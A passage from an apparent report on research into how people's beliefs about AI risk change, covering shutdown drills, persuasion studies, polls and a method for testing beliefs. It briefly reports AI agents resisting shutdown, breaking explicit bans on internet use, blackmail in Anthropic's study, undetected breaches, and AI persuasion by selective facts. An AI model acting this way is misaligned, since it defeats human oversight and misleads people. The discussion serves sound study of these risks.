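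- *Nothing comes back.* The inspectors return a week later to look for leftover accounts, keys and scheduled jobs, and then watch what happens when similar agents start work.

People would have to complete the whole process, from noticing the first sign of misbehavior to shutting down the last copy, before the harm was done. Judging by the Hugging Face attack, that means within hours. In a test of this, the agents should also be in the middle of unfinished tasks, when models are most likely to ignore an order to stop, and should have no clues that they are being tested.

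One successful shutdown drill wouldn't prove much, because even an organisation that passed 20 independent drills in a row could still have a failure rate of up to about 14% (with 95% confidence). For an open-weight model, a drill would also need the cooperation of cloud companies and governments in several countries, and it isn't clear who could order one.

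## What changes people's minds

A short reading or talk can make newcomers more worried about AI, but it has little effect on people who already know the subject well. Weeks of argument between committed opponents changed their estimates of the risk only slightly. Most of the experiments measured worry, and few covered beliefs about AI's goals, obedience or shutdown, so it is hard to say whether people give up the three beliefs when they see evidence against them.

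### Five minutes of reading

Field included an experiment in the survey of researchers and engineers. Respondents rated the nine statements, read one of four short passages, assigned at random, and rated the statements again. Three of the passages were warnings:

- Stuart Russell's "Myths and Moonshine" summarises the worry about alignment.
- Bill Joy's "Why the Future Doesn't Need Us" is mostly about the dangers of other technologies.
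- Leopold Aschenbrenner's *Situational Awareness* describes a vivid scenario set in the near future.

The fourth was a WIRED article on blocking malicious uses of AI. It mentioned neither AGI nor existential risk, so it served as the control.

Concern rose slightly after the readings, but the change was too small to rule out chance. Aschenbrenner's dramatic scenario had much the same effect as the WIRED article. Readers thought most highly of Russell's passage. Field takes the result as a sign that people hold firm views on AI and may become defensive when challenged.

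The experiment was too small to show that. Only 87 people got past the reading, or about 22 per passage. If the changes in individual ratings had a standard deviation of about 0.8 points on the five-point scale, Field would have had a good chance of detecting only differences of about 0.7 points or more between two passages. Field could easily have missed the effect of a passage that moved one reader in three by a full point.

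The written comments are more informative. One reader complained that the passage contained "no evidence, just the usual dramatic narrativization of events", and another objected to extrapolating from a graph. Both were rejecting a kind of argument, and a different kind might have been more persuasive. They also answered before Palisade and Anthropic reported their shutdown and blackmail experiments.

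### Eight weeks of argument

The Forecasting Research Institute's *Results from an adversarial collaboration on AI risk* describes a much longer attempt, published in full as *Roots of Disagreement on AI Risk*. In April and May 2023 the institute brought together 22 people who disagreed strongly. The 11 sceptics were nine superforecasters, who have strong records of predicting all kinds of events, and two experts on AI or related subjects. The 11 concerned participants were all experts, recommended by people at Open Philanthropy and in the wider effective altruism movement. Open Philanthropy also paid for the project.

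Sceptics and people concerned about AI risk spent eight weeks reading, forecasting and arguing, online and in video calls. The median sceptic spent 80 hours on this and the median concerned participant spent 31. The sceptics' median estimate of the chance of an AI-caused existential catastrophe by 2100 rose from 0.10% to 0.12%, and the concerned group's fell from 25% to 20%.

The sceptics' arguments contributed little even to that fall. Of the six concerned participants who lowered their estimates, three said they did so because policymakers and the public had started paying more attention to AI risk after the release of GPT-4.

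Misunderstanding doesn't explain the gap either, since each group could summarise the other's arguments well. The sceptics had read and understood the arguments and still put the risk at about one in a thousand, which is some evidence against Field's suggestion that scepticism comes more from unfamiliarity than from disagreement. But there were only 11 sceptics, and the institute had picked them because they disagreed.

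Part of the gap comes from the definition of existential catastrophe, which covered extinction or a collapse lasting at least a million years. A world in which people had lost all power to AI systems but billions still lived comfortably would not count. When the institute asked about a wider range of very bad outcomes over the next thousand years, the median estimates were 30% for the sceptics and 40% for the concerned group.

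The sceptics' median forecast was that AI would displace humans as the main force shaping the future in 2450, against 2045 for the concerned group, so they weren't claiming that AI would always remain a tool. The groups disagreed about how long AI would take to far surpass people, how often it would develop goals that might lead to extinction, how hard it would be for an advanced AI to kill everyone, and how well society would respond.

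Participants also looked for cruxes, questions whose answers would change their minds. Most had to have an answer by 2030. One of the best was whether METR or a similar group would find that AI had acquired dangerous abilities, such as copying itself without help and avoiding shutdown. The institute expected the answer to narrow the gap between a typical pair of opponents by about 5% on average, from 22.7 to 21.5 percentage points.

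That is a small change for one of the best questions anyone could find. The sceptics distrusted theoretical arguments with many steps, but said real demonstrations of dangerous behaviour would change their views. Both groups also expected to learn a lot from whether their peers changed their minds. The incidents of 2026 provide some of the evidence the sceptics asked for, and another round with the same 22 people would show whether they have changed their views as they said they would.

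### An hour at Harvard

*Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (Kestin and Soares, 2026) reports a survey of the audience at a Harvard book talk on March 11, 2026. Nate Soares, who worked on the corrigibility problem, argued for 13 minutes that sufficiently advanced AI threatens human extinction. Greg Kestin, a physicist, then questioned him for about 35 minutes and raised counterarguments, including that language models may be easier to align because they learn from human writing. The audience asked questions for another 13 minutes.

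Of roughly 180 people in the room, 89 answered the survey both before and after. Their average estimate of the chance that AI causes extinction or similarly severe disempowerment rose from 50.5% to 56.9%. The median answer moved from the 40–60% range to the 60–80% range, which overstates the shift. Of the 89, 54 gave the same answer both times, 29 gave a higher one and six gave a lower one.

| What they had heard before | People | Raised their estimate | Lowered it | Average change |
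|---|---|---|---|---|
| A little | 15 | 60% | 0% | +12 points |
| A moderate amount | 31 | 39% | 10% | +10 points |
| A great deal | 32 | 22% | 3% | +3 points |
| Expert level | 10 | 0% | 20% | −4 points |

Newcomers changed their views most, as one would expect of people who had barely heard the arguments before. Their confidence in their answers also rose most, by 0.80 of a point on a five-point scale, compared with 0.30 for the whole audience. An hour is a short time to become so much more confident about a disputed question. The fall among self-described experts comes from two people.

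The study had no control group. The audience had chosen to hear a talk based on a book called *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, and its median estimate was already ten times the 5% that AI researchers gave when asked a similar question in 2023. Another 40 people answered the first survey but not the second, and some of them may have left unconvinced. Soares both gave the talk and co-wrote the study. The question also asked people to assume that AI companies proceed largely unimpeded. That rules out most of the ways governments might stop them, so the answers are little evidence about the off-switch belief.

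### Texts, videos and headlines

Written warnings can also change opinions, at least for an hour. In *Does Anthropomorphic Language Impact Public Perceptions of AI?*, Hou, Hao and colleagues (2026) gave 815 Americans reading packets of seven or eight pages. Of these readers, 97 received a packet of extracts about AI dangers, including Anthropic's blackmail study and a newspaper article on Geoffrey Hinton's warnings.

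Those 97 readers came to see AI's effect on society less favourably and to have less faith in safety testing. Hou and colleagues report the strength of the evidence for each change as a Bayes factor, which is how many times more likely the data are if opinions changed than if they didn't. It was about 147,000 for the effect on society and 37 for safety testing. These figures don't measure how much opinions changed.

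The result on loss of control was inconclusive, possibly because people rated different statements before and after the reading. The first set was fairly mild, such as that AI can influence opinions. The second included the claim that people may be unable to turn off sufficiently advanced AI. A reader could become more worried and still agree less with the second set than they had with the first. The questions about safety testing also changed, so that result is less certain than its Bayes factor suggests. The result on society doesn't have this problem, because it comes from a single question.

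The other 718 people read neutral explanations of language models or recommendation systems. Half of the explanations described the systems as thinking and deciding, and the other half described the same systems as mechanisms that people use. Hou and colleagues found that, in one sitting, the wording made little difference to readers' views, including their views on loss of control. Critics often worry that phrases such as "the model wants" mislead the public about what AI is, and that effect may still build up over years.

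Changing the content had more effect. In *Presenting Large Language Models as Companions*, Chen, Kim and colleagues (2026) divided 470 non-specialists into four groups, three of which each watched a different video of less than five minutes. The first video presented language models as machines and explained how they generate text, the second presented them as tools and described what they are good for, and the third presented them as companions with intentions of their own. The fourth group saw no video. All the participants then rated how far language models have each of 40 mental capacities, such as having intentions, remembering things or feeling tired.

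People who saw the companion video gave higher ratings than the other groups. The machine and tool videos affected how much people trusted the models and how they felt about them, but not what mental capacities they thought the models had. Chen and colleagues found the same pattern nine months later with 604 people. In that study, the machine video also made people less likely to rely on self-contradictory answers.

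Telling people that a language model is a tool did not make them less inclined to credit it with intentions, perhaps because most already thought of it as a tool. "Having intentions" is also different from being goal-directed.

*Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms* (Hoes and Gilardi, 2025) reports three experiments with 10,800 people in total. Participants saw headlines about AI's catastrophic risks, its present harms or its benefits. They were much more concerned about present harms than existential ones, and the catastrophic headlines did not reduce their concern about present harms. In the University of Zurich's announcement of the study, Gilardi said that public debate shouldn't be "either-or". The finding counters the objection that warnings about extinction distract from problems such as bias. The study leaves open whether headlines can change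 beliefs about AI's goals or shutdown.

### Conversation with an AI model

A passage or video gives everyone the same argument, but sceptics can have different reasons for doubting AI risk. One may believe that people could simply switch an AI off, and another that AI has no goals. An AI model can ask for a person's reasons and respond to those. The experiments on this method concern conspiracy theories and misinformation, so they apply to beliefs about AI risk only by analogy.

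*Just the Facts* (2026) compares several versions of such a conversation to find out why it works. When the AI kept its replies short, roughly halving the length of the conversation, belief in the conspiracy theory still fell by 13.8 points. In another version, participants knew from the start that the AI would try to persuade them, and belief fell by 9.1 points. Neither drop differed detectably from the one in the standard conversation. Only instructing the AI to persuade without evidence or reasoned counterarguments greatly weakened the effect.

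*Dialogues with large language models reduce conspiracy beliefs* supports this explanation. Describing the AI as an expert, or making it sound more human, did not detectably reduce its influence. In theory, a human expert who could produce the same facts as quickly and calmly would be just as persuasive.

AI risk is a harder subject for this method. When someone believes a false story about a past event, a model can usually point to records that contradict it, but there are no such records for what AI systems will do in 2040. A model can describe Palisade's trials and Google DeepMind's reply to them, but the person still has to judge what the results mean for more capable systems. They may also wonder whether a company's model gives a fair account of the dangers of that company's products.

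### Polls before and after the summer of 2026

*From Catastrophic to Concrete* (Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues, 2025) reported that concern about losing control of AI had held steady at around 60% in various polls. In September 2026, after the Hugging Face attack, 73% of Americans told Quinnipiac they were at least somewhat concerned that AI could threaten human survival. Similarly, 27% of American voters thought extinction likely in a poll that ended in early June, and 33% of American adults saw a high risk of it in October.

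Both comparisons suggest that concern rose, but in each one the question wording and the people surveyed differ. Results can vary even when polls ask about the same statement. In 2023, two pollsters asked Americans about the Center for AI Safety's statement on extinction risk. Rethink Priorities found that 59% agreed, while a YouGov poll of voters, which Kestin and Soares cite, found 70%. That 11-point gap is larger than the apparent rise from 27% to 33%.

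If concern did rise, the incidents are only one possible cause. Dario Amodei called for a slower race in September, OpenAI and Anthropic announced pauses, and AI models kept improving. Some of these events were reactions to the incidents, which makes their effects harder to separate. People may also have become more worried about AI because of their jobs or children, and then answered every question about it more pessimistically.

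Suppose a pollster asked the same people the same question in June and September, and concern rose from 50% to 60% among those who had heard of the Hugging Face attack and from 50% to 56% among those who hadn't. Other news that summer could explain six points of the rise in each group, which would leave four for the attack. This estimate would still be rough, because people who follow AI news closely would be more likely to have heard of the attack and would also have heard more of the other news. A better test would be a poll that happened to be under way when OpenAI disclosed its part in the attack. The pollster could compare people interviewed the day before with people interviewed the day after, when little else had changed.

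### How to test one of the beliefs

People can also test a belief for themselves, without waiting for someone to persuade them:

1. State the belief in its absolute form and fix the meaning of its important words.
2. Write down an observation that would count against it, before looking for one.
3. Look where that observation would turn up if the belief were false.
4. Revise the belief by as much as the result justifies.

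People are most likely to skip the second step. The Forecasting Research Institute gives a numerical example. A concerned participant puts the chance of catastrophe at 25% and names a future event that has a 20% chance of happening. If it happens, her estimate will fall to 6.2%, and if it doesn't, her estimate will rise to 29.7%. The weighted average is 0.2 × 6.2 + 0.8 × 29.7 = 25. This average must equal her current estimate, because if she expected her estimate to go up on average, she should raise it now. Someone breaks this rule by saying that a result would confirm their belief but the opposite result would mean nothing.

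The absolute form of the no-goals belief is that AI cannot have goals, where having a goal means steering towards an outcome as circumstances change. An agent that reaches the same outcome by a new route whenever someone blocks the old one would contradict it. A programmer could test for this in an afternoon, on a computer with nothing valuable on it, by asking a coding agent to fix a fault while a colleague renames files and removes tools that the agent would normally use. A system that follows fixed steps would soon get stuck. If the agent finds another way past most of the obstacles, the absolute form is false.

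The newcomer might then revise her belief to "agents pursue only the goals that people give them", which needs a different test, such as offering an agent extra running time if it accepts a lower score. She might also decide that the agent had no real goal because it felt nothing. In that case she has changed what she means by "goal" since the first step, and her new belief no longer conflicts with the argument for loss of control, which doesn't require feelings.

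The absolute form of the obedience belief is that AI never does what its instructions forbid. A single run in which a model takes a clearly forbidden action would refute it. To avoid arguing later about what "clearly" means, someone who holds this belief could show the instructions to colleagues who don't know what the model did and ask them whether the action was allowed. AISI found such cases when it tested GPT-6 Astra. In 2 of 500 runs, the model attacked outside software after AISI had explicitly ruled out using the internet.

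A reasonable revised estimate is that this model breaks a clear ban in about 0.4% of runs like these, though the true rate is probably between 0.05% and 1.4%.

The absolute form of the off-switch belief is that people can always stop a misbehaving AI in time. The Medicare breach is enough to refute it, because nobody noticed the breach until the AI had finished. The modest form is harder to refute. Suppose someone is 90% sure that developers notice serious misbehaviour within a day nine times out of ten, and otherwise thinks they notice it that quickly only half the time. He then learns that OpenAI took longer than a day to notice each of the Medicare breach and the Hugging Face attack.

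Two misses in a row have a probability of 0.1 × 0.1 = 0.01 if he is right, and 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.25 if the alternative is right. His odds were 9 to 1 in favour of his belief. Multiplying the two sides of those odds by 0.01 and 0.25 gives 0.09 to 0.25, so his confidence should fall from 90% to about 26%.

But these two incidents became famous partly because nobody stopped them early, and an agent that someone stops after ten minutes rarely makes the news. So his confidence should fall by less than the calculation suggests. For a better estimate, he would have to choose cases before knowing how they ended, for example by examining every serious alert a company received in a particular month.

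The same procedure works on the agent view. Field's survey includes a strong version of this view, the statement that drives for self-preservation and control "will spontaneously emerge in sufficiently advanced AIs". Because "sufficiently" is undefined, a believer can respond to any model that accepts shutdown by saying it wasn't advanced enough. The first step is therefore to specify a level, such as the leading coding agents of 2026, and restate the view as a claim that any AI at that level will resist an order to stop.

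The absolute claim is false at that level. On Terminal-Bench, Claude Fable 5 obeyed nearly all of about 3,000 such orders in the middle of a task when it could check the operator's signature.

No test result can count against the belief that AI models have drives to avoid correction if obedience shows that a model is hiding those drives and disobedience shows that it has them. Someone who replies that a model behaved well because it suspected a test therefore needs to say in advance what would count against the belief, such as a year of records in which agents at work stop whenever their users interrupt them. A more modest, defensible version is that most goals give an agent some reason to avoid correction. That version can still be wrong, and someone who holds it should name the observation that would show it.

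### Persuasion and education

Some people object that research on changing minds about AI risk is persuasion presented as education, and that a message can work without being true. A study by Trippenbach and colleagues gives good grounds for this objection. They want public pressure for AI regulation, and they tested messages on 1,063 people to find out which would produce it. Messages about risks to jobs and children did best, and messages about existential risk did worst in every demographic group. They think existential risk did worst because people avoid reminders of death, underestimate exponential growth and find it hard to relate to dangers outside their experience.

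They therefore recommend vivid stories of present harm, "regardless of how common they may be". They explain that people judge how often something happens by how easily an example comes to mind, so a tragic story can make an event seem more common than it is. Even a true story can leave a false impression this way. A company that opposed regulation could do the same with a story about a chatbot that spotted a rare disease.

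Fiction also works. *The As-If Machine* (2026) describes a system that helps people write stories about their own lives under different policies. In experiments on science funding (1,007 people) and satellite security (894 people), these stories made the risks feel closer than an expert's account did, by 0.36 and 0.38 standard deviations. They also affected people's policy views more than the expert's account did, by 0.16 standard deviations for science funding and 0.54 for satellites. A well-written story would presumably make even a negligible risk feel close.

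*Just the Facts* provides the best evidence on the other side, since it found that persuasion largely depended on giving people evidence. But a conversation that persuades with accurate evidence can still be dishonest if it leaves out relevant facts. An AI could tell one person only that Grok 4 resisted shutdown in up to 97% of Palisade's trials, and tell another only that Gemini 2.5 Pro complied every time when Google DeepMind gave it clearer instructions. Both people would hear accurate facts but come away with opposite beliefs.

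People may not learn much from such a conversation beyond its conclusion. *Dialogues with AI Reduce Beliefs in Misinformation* (2025) found that talking with an AI reduced people's belief in misinformation but did not give them a lasting ability to recognise it themselves. A warning might help people resist persuasion. In *A light-touch AI literacy intervention helps protect against AI political persuasion* (2026), some participants read a short general warning before a model tried to change their opinion, and in one study others also learned the model's particular motives. The protection reported in the title seems to conflict with *Just the Facts*, where knowing that the AI wanted to persuade them did not detectably protect people. The warnings may have included more information than that, or people may be easier to protect on political questions, which are harder to settle with facts.

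An experiment could separate education from persuasion by measuring how accurately people predict results instead of how worried they are. Researchers would give one group the best case for the off-switch belief, a second group the best case against it, and a third group something unrelated to read. Everyone would then predict the results of a shutdown experiment they hadn't seen, such as how often agents ignore a signed order when their task is nearly finished. If the readings educate people, the first two groups' predictions should move closer together and be more accurate than the third group's. If the readings only persuade people, the first two groups' predictions should move apart and be no more accurate than before.
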